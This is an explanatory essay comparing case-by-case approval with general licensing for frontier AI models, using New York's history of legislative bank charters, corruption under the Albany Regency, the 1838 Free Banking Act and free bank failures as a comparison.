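# Case-by-case approval versus general licensing for frontier AI systems

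## How case-by-case approval and general licensing differ

Case-by-case approval and general licensing are two ways for a government to authorize frontier AI systems, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Under case-by-case approval, an authority must approve each model, or each release, before it can go ahead. A general license gives permission to every developer who meets its published conditions.

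American states faced the same choice over corporations. In the early United States, people who wanted to found a bank usually needed a special charter, an act of the legislature that created one named corporation and set its powers. During the nineteenth century, the states switched to general incorporation, which lets anyone who meets stated conditions form a corporation without such an act. The comparison is useful because the states tried both designs on the same kinds of business and left a long record of who gained from each, though a badly run bank and a dangerous model do different kinds of damage.

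The choice became practical for AI in 2026, when the United States government began deciding on individual model releases. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), on June 12 the Commerce Department required the developer Anthropic to get a license before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, even to its own foreign employees. The department dropped the requirement on June 30, but Congress had taken up the subject by the autumn. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a draft bill that Senate negotiators were working on. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, described a bill that would require laboratories to get a permit from a new federal department for work on "advanced"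 AI and let the department's secretary define "advanced".

### Four separate choices

The word "licensing" covers at least four choices, and a government can make each of them separately.

Under case-by-case approval, an official studies each application and approves or rejects it. Under general licensing, the developer checks its own system against the licence conditions and, if it complies, goes ahead without an individual decision.

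It can also publish binding criteria or leave decisions to the discretion of officials. The June letter sat at the discretionary end. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had an interest in the matter, but it did not object to individual decisions as such. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and asked for a transparent process under a statute.

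Criteria can also be partly public. Ten days before the letter, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) set up a voluntary scheme for early government access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered using a classified benchmark, so a developer who has read the order may still have to ask whether its model is covered.

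The number of permissions also matters. If a city issues a fixed number of taxi permits, the holders will earn more than they would in an open market because the cap keeps out competitors. Economists call this extra profit a rent, and it remains even if the city awards the permits through a clear procedure with published criteria.

Finally, the permission can apply to the model or to the developer. A developer's license covers later models too, much as a driver's license covers any number of trips, while a developer licensed model by model needs a new one each time. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, goes further and imagines separate licenses for different activities, with Microsoft holding one for the data centers, while OpenAI holds one to train a model there and applies for another to deploy it. Lawmakers face a related question in deciding whom a law covers at all.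 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists four possible bases for that threshold: properties of the developer, the cost of the model, what the model can do, and how widely people use it.

Drug approvals and legislative bank charters are both individual decisions about one named applicant, but they differ in whether a set test applies and whether the number of approvals may be limited. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works under a statute that tells applicants what they have to prove, and approving one company's drug does not take a place from another company. A legislature granting bank charters had no such test to apply. Members could turn down a bank because they disliked its backers, and they could keep the number of banks low to please existing banks.

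| | Separate decision for each case | Criteria | Number of permissions | Object of the permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special charter | Yes | Legislature's discretion | Legislature can hold it down | One company |
| General incorporation | No | Published in a statute | Open | Any company that qualifies |
| Drug approval | Yes | Statutory test, with room for judgment | Open | One product |

Even if special charters bred favoritism, approving AI models one at a time would not necessarily do the same. That depends on how much of the favoritism came from deciding each case individually, and how much from deciding without a set standard or from limiting the number of charters.

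### Specific and general permits

The most developed legal treatment of the first choice comes from administrative law. In *The Permit Power Revisited*, Biber and Ruhl (2014) responded to Richard Epstein, a law professor who had condemned regulatory permitting as a "racket" two decades earlier. They conceded that the power to permit is vast and open to abuse, but thought that Epstein had exaggerated its faults and that one kind of permit avoids many of the abuses.

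Biber and Ruhl (2016), in a shorter version of *The Permit Power Revisited*, place permits on a spectrum between exemptions, where nobody needs permission, and prohibitions, where nobody can get it. For a specific permit, the agency gathers facts about one applicant's project, deliberates, and issues a document tailored to that project. For a general permit, the agency defines a category of activity without a particular applicant before it, and lets anyone in the category proceed with little or no further effort. Under specific permits the activity is "prohibited until permitted", while under general permits it is "permitted until prohibited". Case-by-case approval of AI models is a form of specific permit, and a general license is a form of general permit.

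General and specific permits differ mainly in when the agency does the work. An agency issuing a general permit must first judge whether the whole category is likely to cause significant harm, take public comments and perhaps defend the result in court. After that it has little to do for each user. An agency that issues specific permits can start with a procedure and an office, and postpone the hard questions until someone submits a long application. For each application, it then has to assess the file, negotiate terms, hear the public and write an order that a court may review.

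A general permit gives the agency more control than an exemption, because the agency can attach conditions, demand information and require a worrying project to go through individual review. In some programs, the applicant files a notice of intent describing what it will do and may start unless the agency intervenes. But if officials in effect review and approve each use of a general permit, a court may decide that they are issuing individual orders and require the procedures that apply to such orders.

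In Biber and Ruhl's account, general permits have mixed effects on the control of officials. A general permit limits what the agency can do to the firms it regulates, because the agency has in effect invited anyone who meets the conditions to go ahead, and revoking the whole permit may take a public hearing or new rulemaking. But the public has less control over individual projects, because nobody will know there is anything to object to unless someone outside government regularly reads the notices. If the permit requires no notice, the agency itself doesn't know who is active.

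Specific permits hurt competition even when officials are scrupulous. Much of the expense of applying is fixed, so it burdens small firms most, and companies that have applied before find the process easier.

Biber and Ruhl propose a default rule for choosing between general and specific permits, based on the risk of harm and how much instances of the activity differ from one another. The agency should use general permits when both are low, specific permits when both are high, and something in between in mixed cases. Seven other considerations can shift the choice toward general permits, including heavy barriers to small firms and the lack of any real need for new information. They advise against relying on any one of these alone, especially political resistance.

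The default rule probably weighs against a pure general license for frontier models, because their high risk is the reason for regulating them. It is harder to say how much the models vary. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a detailed proposal for approving models individually, argues that frontier models are few and that developers build them in a standard sequence of steps. The small number makes individual review practical, but the standard sequence, if anything, supports common conditions. Smith points out, however, that leading developers keep finding new capabilities and safety problems after release, so two models built the same way may still differ in what matters most. An agency that has watched builders fill in wetlands for decades knows roughly how much those projects vary, but nobody has a comparable record for frontier models.

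Special charters fall outside Biber and Ruhl's definition of a permit, which an administrative agency issues under a statute and a court can review. The legislature itself granted these charters, so a disappointed applicant had no agency decision to challenge in court.

### Rules, standards and the number of applications

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55, has its content before anyone acts. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, gets its content afterwards, when a judge applies it. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more for people to interpret and for adjudicators to apply. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can find out cheaply beforehand what it requires. He treats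 the level of detail as a separate question, since a rule can be one line long or run to hundreds of pages.

The analogy fits AI licensing a little loosely, because a regulator who approves models decides before release, not after an accident. But the developer may already have paid for the training by then. If it learns only then what the reviewer wanted, it is in much the same position as the driver in front of the judge.

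An example with invented figures shows how the costs work. Suppose that writing a general rule takes an agency 1,000 staff-days, and that checking each application against it takes 10. Individual review takes only 100 staff-days to set up, but 60 for each application. For *n* applications the totals are:

- general rule: 1,000 + 10*n*
- individual review: 100 + 60*n*

The rule and individual review each take 1,180 staff-days at 18 applications, the point where 900 = 50*n*. With 10 applications, the rule takes 1,100 staff-days and individual review takes 700. With 40, the rule takes 1,400 and individual review takes 2,500.

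The number of applications an agency reviews depends partly on whether it licenses models or developers. If five developers each release eight models a year, the agency makes 40 decisions if it licenses models and five if it licenses developers.

The calculation also assumes that the rule lasts. With six applications a year for five years, the rule takes 1,300 staff-days if the agency writes it once, while individual review takes 1,900. If the agency has to write the rule afresh every year, the rule takes 5,300 staff-days, and it requires fewer staff-days than individual review only at about 20 applications a year, or 98 over the five years. If each yearly update takes only 200 staff-days, seven applications a year are enough.

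General licensing rules for AI may need frequent rewriting. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which favors approving models before release, warns that American rulemaking procedures may be too slow for the technology. Rapid change also burdens individual review, since reviewers have to keep learning new tests, and the 60 staff-days might well become 90.

The calculation leaves out several things that matter more than staff time, the first of which is error. A general rule will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, because its drafters could not foresee every case. Suppose the rule gets one case in ten wrong that a reviewer would have got right, and each mistake does as much harm as losing 500 staff-days. That adds an average of 50 staff-days per application under the rule, which cancels its whole advantage, so it never becomes the less burdensome design, however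 many applications there are. For models that might help someone build a weapon, 500 is surely far too low. But the calculation depends on reviewers judging better than the rule, and they may not, because the science of testing models is still young.

The break-even calculation also leaves out delay and applicants' staff time. If each review takes 60 working days, two reviewers who each work 220 days a year can finish seven reviews a year. The eighth applicant has to wait until the following year, even though nobody has found a problem with its model. If individual review takes each applicant 50 more staff-days than complying with the rule, the break-even point falls from 18 applications to nine.

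The calculation also depends on officials spending their 60 days examining the model. Officials with discretion can grant or withhold something valuable, so applicants will put effort into being liked. Firms also lobby over the text of general rules, and a large developer may welcome a condition that smaller ones can't afford to meet. But that lobbying happens once, over text that applies to everyone, so rivals have a chance to see it and push back.

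### One developer under both designs

Suppose that a company called Tern, with sixty employees, plans its first frontier model.

Under case-by-case approval modeled on Salvador's proposal, Tern applies before it trains anything. It describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how capabilities will grow during training and shows that its security measures work. The regulator then grants a training authorization. During training, Tern and the regulator list requirements specific to the model, and Tern plans an experiment to meet each one. After training, Tern runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.

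Suppose the regulator's only concern is that the model might help a novice break into a hospital's computers, and it asks for more tests. Tern cannot release the model in the meantime, so each week without a decision has the same effect as a refusal. A larger rival reuses half the paperwork from its previous model, which the regulator approved last year.

If the agency's final decision is to reject the application, Tern gets a written order and can challenge it in court. The judges will mostly ask whether the agency followed the statute and had evidence for its findings, and even if Tern wins, they may only send the application back to the same officials. Much also depends on the statute's wording. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Tern can argue that its model passed the tests if the statute says the agency "shall"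 approve any model that does, but its case is much weaker if the statute says the agency "may" approve.

Under a general license, the agency set the conditions the year before, including a security standard, tests with pass marks, and a duty to report incidents. Tern could have commented on the draft, but at the time it had twelve employees and no lawyer, and the comments came mainly from its larger competitors. Now Tern checks that it meets the conditions, files a notice, and waits thirty days. The agency doesn't respond, which counts as permission, so Tern releases the model. Officials may not have looked closely at it.

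Two months later, an outside researcher shows that the model is good at a kind of attack that the tests do not cover. Tern has met every condition. The agency can try to withdraw Tern's permission, or it can change the conditions for everybody, which takes longer. If it moves against Tern alone, it has to justify stopping something lawful, and Tern can appeal to keep permission it already holds. Unless the agency has emergency powers, customers go on using the model during the dispute. If Tern published the full model for anyone to download, the agency cannot recall the copies even if it wins quickly.

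Under case-by-case approval, Tern must repeat the authorization, experiments and review for its next model. Under general licensing, it files another notice, or nothing if the license belongs to the company. In that case, the agency may not learn of the model until the public does.

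## Bank charters granted one at a time in New York before 1838

New York's legislature considered bank charters one at a time until 1837 and approved few. *Bank Chartering and Political Corruption in Antebellum New York* (Bodenhorn 2006) counts four charters before 1800 and 28 between 1800 and 1820.

A charter let investors pool their money in a corporation. It was also the only legal way into banking, because a state law of 1804 barred unincorporated firms from the business. Banks earned much of their income by lending their own notes, printed promises to pay the holder in gold or silver coin on demand. As long as the holders did not all ask for coin at once, a bank could collect interest on more money than it had in its vault.

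The legislature kept the number of charters low, so chartered banks faced little competition and earned higher profits than they could have in a competitive market. Shares in New York City banks regularly sold for 25 to 30 percent above face value. Good management may explain part of that premium, but it can't explain why investors asked for more shares than were on offer in nearly every new bank before it had made any loans.

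### The case for judging each bank

The legislature had a respectable reason to grant charters sparingly. Banknotes circulated as money, so when a bank failed, the losses fell on shopkeepers and laborers who had never dealt with it. Legislators thought they owed the public protection from reckless promoters. Deciding on each charter separately let them examine the people behind a bank and set terms. Charters contained many restrictions and often made shareholders liable for the bank's debts if it failed through fraud or incompetence.

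Between 1784 and 1811, New York passed general incorporation laws that let churches, schools and other nonprofit bodies form without special charters. These bodies could do much less damage than banks, so the division roughly matches the one Biber and Ruhl's default rule would produce.

The fear of bank failures was reasonable. The Bank of Columbia, in Hudson, got its charter in 1793 and failed in 1829. *Banks, Hudson, Columbia County, New York*, by the local historian Ellis, describes severe losses to individuals and a panic throughout the county. Critics alleged that the bank had abandoned sound business principles after its first president died and had become a political tool. If they were right, the case also shows a limit of judging applicants, since the legislators who approved the founders in 1793 could not know who would run the bank decades later.

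In Bodenhorn's view, bankers won charters more for their skill at working the political process than at banking, and cautious legislators knew it, which made them even more reluctant to approve new banks.

### From petition to charter

A group of would-be bankers first petitioned the legislature, often delivering the petition in person. In the Assembly, the lower house, an eight-member banking committee chose which petitions to turn into bills. The Assembly and the Senate then had to pass the bill. Once a bill became law, the administrators named in it took subscriptions for shares in the new bank and decided how many each subscriber would get.

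Bodenhorn followed the petitions through these stages for the years 1830 to 1837, using reports in the *Albany Evening Journal*, an opposition newspaper.

| Year | Petitions to the Assembly | Bills reported by committee | Bills passed by the Assembly | Charters enacted | Charters as a share of petitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1830 | 23 | 22 | 12 | 9 | 39.1% |
| 1831 | 54 | 36 | 26 | 9 | 16.7% |
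| 1832 | 91 | 49 | 19 | 7 | 7.7% |
| 1833 | 83 | 38 | 22 | 8 | 9.6% |
| 1834 | 92 | 31 | 21 | 8 | 8.7% |
| 1835 | 20 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 1836 | 118 | 54 | 32 | 12 | 10.2% |
| 1837 | 54 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 535 | 236 | 134 | 53 | 9.9% |

In five of the eight years, fewer than 10 percent of petitions led to a charter. More than half of all petitions, 299 of 535, never got out of the committee.

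The number of charters barely changed with the number of petitions. The legislature granted nine charters in 1830, when it had 23 petitions, and eight in 1834, when it had 92. Unless the quality of applicants collapsed in four years, that looks more like rationing than judging each bank on its merits. The low success rate is less informative and does not prove corruption, because a careful legislature would also turn down weak applicants. The percentages are also only approximate, since some groups probably petitioned more than once and the Senate received petitions of its own.

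### Bribery and the Bank of America

Allegations of bribery date back to at least 1804, when it emerged that a state senator had promised two others shares in the Merchants' Bank of New York City and guaranteed that they could resell the shares at a large profit once the charter passed.

The biggest scandal came in 1812 over the Bank of America, a New York City bank unrelated to the present company of that name. Its promoters held stock in the First Bank of the United States, whose federal charter Congress had refused to renew the year before. They asked for a capital of $6 million, six times that of the largest bank in the city. The promoters were Federalists and Republicans dominated the legislature, so they hired two prominent Republicans, David Thomas and Solomon Southwick, to lobby for them.

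According to the Papers of Abraham Lincoln's *Bank of America (New York, NY)*, the public terms of the bank's charter required it to put $600,000 into state funds, most of it for schools, and to lend $2 million for roads, canals, farming and manufacturing. The directors later cut the bank's capital, citing the War of 1812, and reduced what the state was to receive.

In March 1812 Governor Daniel Tompkins suspended the legislature for sixty days, accusing four assemblymen and a senator of taking bribes from the bank's lobbyists. Prosecutors charged several of the bank's agents, and one of them, a former clergyman, went to the state penitentiary. According to the Wikipedia article *36th New York State Legislature*, the two main lobbyists stood trial, Thomas for trying to bribe Senator Casper Rouse and Southwick for trying to bribe Alexander Sheldon, the speaker of the Assembly. Juries acquitted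 both men. According to Bodenhorn, the senator and the speaker had refused to testify. The bank already had its charter by then, since both houses had approved it shortly after they reconvened.

More came out in 1820, when a newspaper alleged that the bank had bought the support of three leading Federalists from Columbia County. Ellis recounts that one of the three, Elisha Williams, testified in the Assembly inquiry that followed that he had made a deal with the bank's agents before the charter passed. The Bank of America would let the Bank of Columbia overdraw its account by up to $150,000 for fifteen years at 3 percent interest, and Williams himself would keep the benefit. If the usual rate was 6 percent, as in the bank's later offer, the arrangement was worth up to $4,500 a year, or $67,500 over the full term. The Bank of America's president later persuaded Williams to take $20,000 in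 cash instead. Williams gave $5,000 each to Jacob Rutsen Van Rensselaer and to William W. Van Ness, a judge of the state supreme court, who had both agreed to guarantee the overdraft.

Van Ness's court sat on a council that could veto bills, and he had voted there for the charter. He had also presided over Thomas's trial. Williams testified that Van Ness knew nothing of the deal until the charter had passed and that he took the money reluctantly. Ellis calls the outcome a complete vindication of Van Ness, but it relied heavily on the testimony of Williams, who had paid him.

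Most bribes were smaller, and promoters usually offered shares. Few petitions succeeded, so a promoter who paid cash would probably lose it. Promised shares cost nothing if the bill failed, and they gave the legislator a reason to make sure it passed. Many legislators did not think of shares as bribes. When Alvah Bebee faced charges of bribing an assemblyman in the early 1830s, his lawyer protested that other members had openly received stock in banks whose charters they had voted on. The Assembly reprimanded Bebee and let him go. The law forbade legislators to vote on a charter in which they had a personal interest. Some sat out the vote, but nothing stopped them from trading favors with colleagues who did vote.

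### The Albany Regency and the distribution of shares

During the 1820s, control of the charters passed to a party machine. Martin Van Buren, the future president, built a disciplined organization out of quarreling Republican factions, and opponents called its leadership the Albany Regency. A few men set policy in private, sent orders to the party's legislators in Albany, and spread them across the state through friendly newspapers. They also controlled thousands of local appointments, and officeholders who did not serve the party could lose their posts.

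The Regency's leaders used bank charters to reward loyal party members, mainly through the distribution of shares, but Bodenhorn finds that they generally did not use the charters to enrich themselves. The administrators named in each charter could allot shares to whomever they liked, within legal limits. In 1825 the opposition press reported that the administrators of the Commercial Bank of Albany had given most of the stock to themselves and a few friends. In 1833 Assemblyman Isaac Van Duzer tried to cut the number of shares that administrators of a bank in Herkimer County could take from 200 to 50. The Assembly rejected the change by a wide margin, and he complained that the Regency "manifested no disposition to surrender the source of 'Spoils.'"

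The best-documented case is the Jefferson County Bank of Watertown, chartered in 1836. More than 500 people subscribed for its 12,000 shares. The nine administrators came from both parties, but the Regency's side had a five-to-four majority and its plan prevailed. Each administrator took the legal maximum of 250 shares, and seven other men received 7,695 between them. Sixteen people thus got 83 percent of the shares. When investigators looked into the bank, 36 people held all its shares.

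This account comes from the state's bank commissioners, whom the Regency had appointed, while much of the evidence against the Regency comes from its enemies in the press. The commissioners considered the case typical.

Share prices for country banks are not on record, so the exact value of such an allotment is unknown. If shares had a par value of $100 and resold at the 25 percent premium common in New York City, someone who got 250 shares at par could make $6,250 by selling them. Keeping them might be worth more, because banks of the period often lent to their own shareholders and officers, although the evidence for New York is mostly anecdotal. A frustrated borrower could not become an insider just by changing parties, because the party machine rewarded long and open service.

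The distribution of bank shares has no direct counterpart in AI approvals. A bank charter created a new company whose shares somebody had to distribute, while a developer applying to release a model already has owners. Officials could still favor one developer over another, but they would have no stock to hand out.

### Venal and systematic corruption

In *The Concept of Systematic Corruption in American History*, the economic historian John Wallis (2006) distinguishes two kinds of corruption. In venal corruption, private interests use the political process to enrich themselves, for instance by paying officials for favors. In systematic corruption, politicians limit entry into a profitable business and hand out the resulting rents to hold together a coalition that can control the government. Wallis considers systematic corruption far more damaging to the economy because it depends on keeping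 markets closed.

The promised shares of 1804 and the Bebee case were venal corruption. So was most of the Bank of America affair, in which Federalist promoters paid Republicans to win over a Republican legislature. But according to Williams, Judge Van Ness backed the charter so that a Federalist bank could offset the influence of the Manhattan Company, a Republican bank. That motive is closer to systematic corruption, though the Federalists were not in power.

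The Regency's allotments of shares fit the systematic pattern much better. They also show why laws against bribery were not enough, since the administrators in Watertown each took exactly the number of shares the law allowed. The petition figures show the scarcity that both kinds of corruption depend on, but not which kind occurred.

Wallis calls the Regency "a classic case of systematic corruption", in which only political allies received charters and the bankers repaid the party with financial support. Bodenhorn's evidence supports the claim about favoritism better than the claim about repayment, because it documents rewards to party members but doesn't quantify the money the party received. "Only" also seems too strong, because in Watertown the four administrators from the other party took their full 250 shares as well, perhaps in exchange for keeping quiet.

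New York was unusual in using its banks this way. Most other states that restricted banking took a share of the rents as public revenue. Banks supplied about a fifth of the average state's revenue before the Civil War, but they supplied more than 10 percent of New York's in only one decade. Bodenhorn suggests that the party may have been reluctant to tax its own members' banks, though he notes that New York had relatively little banking to tax.

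### Why the opposition kept the system

Parties out of power regularly denounced special charters but seldom abolished them after winning. Bodenhorn (2021) notes in *The Political Distribution of Economic Privilege in Van Buren's New York* that handing out economic privileges was one of the main functions of American state governments at the time. A party that ended the practice would lose its means of rewarding supporters. Lamoreaux and Wallis (2023) argue in *Democracy, Capitalism, and Equality* that elections could make the problem worse, because the less certain a government is of staying in office, the more it is tempted to secure its position with favors.

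If a party wins on a promise to open banking to everyone and keeps that promise, its opponents get the same benefits as its supporters, and the party has less to offer in the next election. If it then loses, the winners can repeal the reform and charter banks for their own friends. Lamoreaux adds in *The Achievement of General Laws* that the losers risked being shut out of the banks as well as the government.

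New York's Republicans distrusted banks and economic privilege while Federalists controlled the state's first banks, but they dropped their objections early on, once they saw how useful a bank could be to a party. The Whigs, who won the legislature in the autumn of 1837, broke this pattern by passing a general banking law the following spring.

### Reforms within the system

In 1821, New York tried to fix special chartering rather than abandon it. Its new constitution required a two-thirds majority in both houses for every bank charter. Supporters expected that only deserving banks would pass. Critics replied that promoters would simply have to win over more legislators, by whatever means. The rule also let just over a third of either house block a bank.

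The rule nearly stopped the creation of new banks. The legislature chartered only twelve from 1821 to 1828, and none from 1826 to 1828. Between 1820 and 1830, bank capital per person fell from $15.38 to $12.44 in New York, while in Massachusetts it rose from $20.26 to $31.61. By the end of 1828, New York also faced a crisis because the charters of 30 of its 40 banks were due to expire within five years.

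Van Buren, who had just become governor, responded with the Safety Fund Act of 1829. Every bank that received a new or renewed charter had to pay into a common fund, which would reimburse noteholders and depositors if a member bank failed. The act also standardized the terms of charters and set up one of the country's first agencies for supervising banks.

Legislators had less to fear from approving a bad bank once the cost of a failure fell mainly on other banks. They granted 64 new charters and 29 renewals between 1829 and 1836. The share of counties without a bank fell from 66 percent in 1830 to 27 percent in 1837. New York still had only $16.43 of bank capital per person in 1837, compared with $54.99 in Massachusetts. Eleven Safety Fund banks eventually failed.

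The act did little about favoritism. The original proposal of 1828 would have let anyone who backed their notes with bonds open a bank, but Van Buren had this removed because, in Bodenhorn's account, it would have deprived the party of an important source of rewards. This is probably the clearest evidence of systematic corruption in this history, since Van Buren chose a closed system when an open one had already been proposed. A defender could argue that insured banks still needed screening, because careful banks would be paying for careless ones, but the allotments in Watertown seven years later had nothing to do with screening.

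The Safety Fund gave all banks similar terms, but it set no standard for who should get a charter and left the legislature free to ration them. Favoritism continued, which suggests that standard terms are not enough to prevent it while charters are scarce and legislators have discretion over who gets them. New York never tried individual decisions with a binding test and no limit on the number of charters, so its experience cannot show whether individual decisions would still have led to favoritism under those conditions.

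In 1837, after the commissioners' report, the legislature finally required administrators to auction shares publicly to residents of the bank's home county. Each buyer could purchase up to five shares on the first day and ten on any later day, and could not resell them until three months after the bank had raised all its capital. No bank sold shares under these rules, because the legislature never granted another bank charter.

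## New York's free banking law of 1838 and its successors

On April 18, 1838, New York passed the Free Banking Act, which ended the legislature's role in deciding who could open a bank. Banking became "free" in the sense that anyone who met the act's conditions could enter the business. A state senate committee had just described the old charter system as "utterly at war with equal rights and free government".

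Bodenhorn traces much of the support for the law to western and southern New York, where merchants had few banks. Many people there had joined the Anti-Masonic party, which began as a protest against Freemasons' influence over the courts and grew into a campaign against privilege in general. The financial panic of 1837 then helped the Whigs win the legislature. Governor William Marcy, a Regency man, publicly recommended reform but privately opposed it, and he signed the bill reluctantly.

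### Bonds as security for notes

An association of investors needed at least $100,000 in capital to open a bank, while an individual banker could start with much less. Bodenhorn finds that by March 1850, 29 of the 47 individual banks had $20,000 or less. No official asked whether the founders were competent or whether their town needed a bank.

The law focused on banknotes. A bank could not print its own and had to deposit securities with the state comptroller, who gave it registered notes in return. According to Chest of Books' *Free Banking System*, the comptroller could accept bonds of the United States, New York or other approved states. Mortgages could make up as much as half of the deposit if they paid at least 6 percent interest and the land was worth twice the debt. The bank still collected interest on its securities and earned more by lending the notes.

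If a bank refused to exchange its notes for coin, the comptroller could sell the securities and divide the money among the noteholders. Depositors got none of it. At the state's constitutional convention of 1846, some delegates defended this difference by calling the depositor a "voluntary creditor" who had chosen the bank, while people often had to accept whatever notes were in circulation. The new constitution gave noteholders the first claim on a failed bank's other assets as well. It also made shareholders liable, up to the amount of their stock, for debts their bank took on after 1849.

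Registration improved on the charter system. *State Banking Before the Civil War* (Dewey and Chaddock, 1910) describes the 1841 failure of the Bank of Buffalo, a chartered bank that could legally issue up to $200,000 in notes. The state eventually redeemed more than $435,000 of them. A free bank could not easily exceed its limit in this way, because it got its notes from the comptroller. In 1843 the legislature made the chartered banks register their notes too.

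An example with invented figures shows how much the noteholders' protection depended on the bonds. A banker buys state bonds at face value with $10,000 in coin. He deposits them with the comptroller, who gives him $10,000 in notes, and he uses the notes to buy more bonds to deposit. After five purchases he has deposited $50,000 in bonds, and he lends the last $10,000 in notes to local merchants. The public now holds $50,000 of his notes. His bonds and loans total $60,000, so on paper he could redeem every note and get his $10,000 back.

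Then the bonds lose 20 percent of their value and worried noteholders ask for coin. The banker has met every condition in the law but has no coin, so the comptroller sells the bonds for $40,000, which pays 80 cents on the dollar. The noteholders can get the other 20 cents only if every merchant repays his loan. If the bonds instead lose 40 percent, the sale raises $30,000, and the noteholders lose at least 20 cents on the dollar even if every merchant repays.

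Dewey and Chaddock report that in 1850 a state senate committee found 25 free banks with a combined capital of $1.6 million that had lent only $80,000. These banks made their money from a loophole in the redemption rules. A law of 1840 required country banks to redeem their notes in New York City or Albany but let them deduct half a percent, so a bank could buy back its own notes for 99.5 cents on the dollar and issue them again. The committee estimated that $8 million of such notes were redeemed about four times a year, which would have made the deduction worth $160,000 annually. The legislature halved the deduction in 1851.

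The bond requirement also made the currency less flexible, since a bank had to buy more bonds before it could issue more notes. Dewey and Chaddock compare 25 free banks with 25 chartered banks of about the same total capital over the period 1848 to 1851. The chartered banks' notes in circulation peaked at almost $5 million, and the free banks' at about $3.5 million. As trade picked up and slowed down, the chartered banks' circulation also varied almost twice as much as the free banks' did.

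### Bank capital in three states

Bodenhorn's figures for bank capital per person, in dollars of the time, make it possible to compare New York with two neighbors.

| Year | New York | Massachusetts | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1837 | $16.43 | $54.99 | $14.86 |
| 1840 | $15.15 | $45.75 | $14.04 |
| 1845 | $15.94 | $36.24 | $7.32 |
| 1850 | $15.29 | $37.13 | $7.43 |
| 1855 | $24.19 | $53.05 | $7.67 |
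| 1860 | $28.72 | $54.00 | $8.80 |

New York's figure rose 75 percent, from $16 to $29. In Pennsylvania, where the legislature controlled charters until 1860, it fell from $15 to $9. Lamoreaux and Wallis take New York's increase as a sign that the old system had produced large rents, since so much capital came in once the legislature stopped keeping it out.

The timing only partly supports them. New York had 7 percent less bank capital per person in 1850 than in 1837, and nearly all the growth came in the prosperous decade that followed. If investors had been waiting for the law to change, some of that growth should have come sooner. But the years after the panic were bad for banks everywhere, and New York did better than Massachusetts, which lost a third of its bank capital per person over the same period, and Pennsylvania, which lost half.

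Three states are too few to separate the effect of the law from their other differences. New York City was becoming the country's financial center and would probably have attracted capital under most laws. But bank capital per person also rose in the state's westernmost counties, from $6.64 in 1837 to $14.44 in 1857, compared with a rise from $56.17 to $65.38 in the district containing the city. The share of counties without a bank fell from 27 percent to 5 percent over the same period, although it had already fallen by more under the Safety Fund.

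Massachusetts had by far the most bank capital, and it got there without a general law. Lamoreaux and Wallis describe entry there as effectively open by the 1820s. The legislature still passed a separate act for each bank, but it passed many of them. This suggests that the number of permissions mattered more than whether the legislature granted them individually. One state is weak evidence for that, but it shows that a general law was not the only way to open up banking.

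The figures also overstate capital because they take the banks' stated amounts at face value. Dewey and Chaddock describe how the City Bank in Lowell, Massachusetts, was supposed to start with $75,000 in coin but borrowed $63,000 of it from other banks, on the understanding that it would return the money. In Rhode Island, they report, shareholders paid for at least two-thirds of all bank capital between 1800 and 1860 with their own promissory notes. Even accurate capital figures would measure the amount of banking in a state rather than its safety.

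### Why free banks failed

Michigan's free banking law, passed in March 1837, a year before New York's, let banks secure their notes with mortgages and personal guarantees. Land prices were near the top of a boom, and a mortgage had no market price that an official could look up. When banks across the country stopped paying out coin that spring, Michigan's legislature let its new banks do the same, so for a while a banker could issue notes without having to redeem them. The law required each bank to hold some coin, but promoters carted the same coin from bank to bank ahead of the state's inspectors. About forty banks opened, and nearly all of them had closed by the end of 1839.

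Stories like these gave free banking its reputation for "wildcat" banks, whose owners issued as many notes as they could and disappeared. Arthur Rolnick and Warren Weber, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, checked that reputation against state records in *New Evidence on the Free Banking Era* (1983). They counted how many free banks in four states closed, and how many of the closed banks paid noteholders less than full value.

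| State | Free banks | Closed | Paid noteholders less than full value |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 449 | 160 | 34 |
| Wisconsin | 140 | 79 | 37 |
| Indiana | 104 | 89 | 24 |
| Minnesota | 16 | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 709 | 339 | 104 |

Almost half of the free banks closed. Most of those paid their noteholders in full, but about 15 percent of all the free banks did not. That share was 8 percent in New York, around 25 percent in Indiana and Wisconsin, and 56 percent in Minnesota, though Minnesota had only 16 banks. Bodenhorn notes that noteholders of New York's failed free banks lost a good deal in the 1840s, but that by the 1850s their loss rate was well below that of noteholders of failed Safety Fund banks.

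Economic historians have explained the failures in three ways. Hugh Rockoff, in *The Free Banking Era* (1975), attributes the worst of them to fraud, which was profitable only where a state overvalued the bonds backing a bank's notes. Suppose a bond with a face value of $100 sells for $60, and the state issues $95 in notes against it. A promoter can buy the bond, spend the notes, abandon the bank and keep $35. Minnesota came close to this by accepting railroad bonds at 95 percent of their face value, although they sold for far less.

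Rolnick and Weber think that fraud explains only a few of the bank failures. Swindlers would have closed their banks soon after opening them, regardless of bond prices, but most of the failures came in clusters when state bond prices fell. In Wisconsin, for example, many banks held the bonds of southern states, whose prices collapsed as the Civil War approached.

In *Free Bank Failures* (2010), Matthew Jaremski uses the balance sheets of individual banks to examine why a fall in bond prices did so much damage. He emphasizes undiversified portfolios. Free banks had to keep a large part of their assets in bonds to issue notes, while chartered banks could spread theirs across loans and other investments, so the same fall in prices hurt free banks more.

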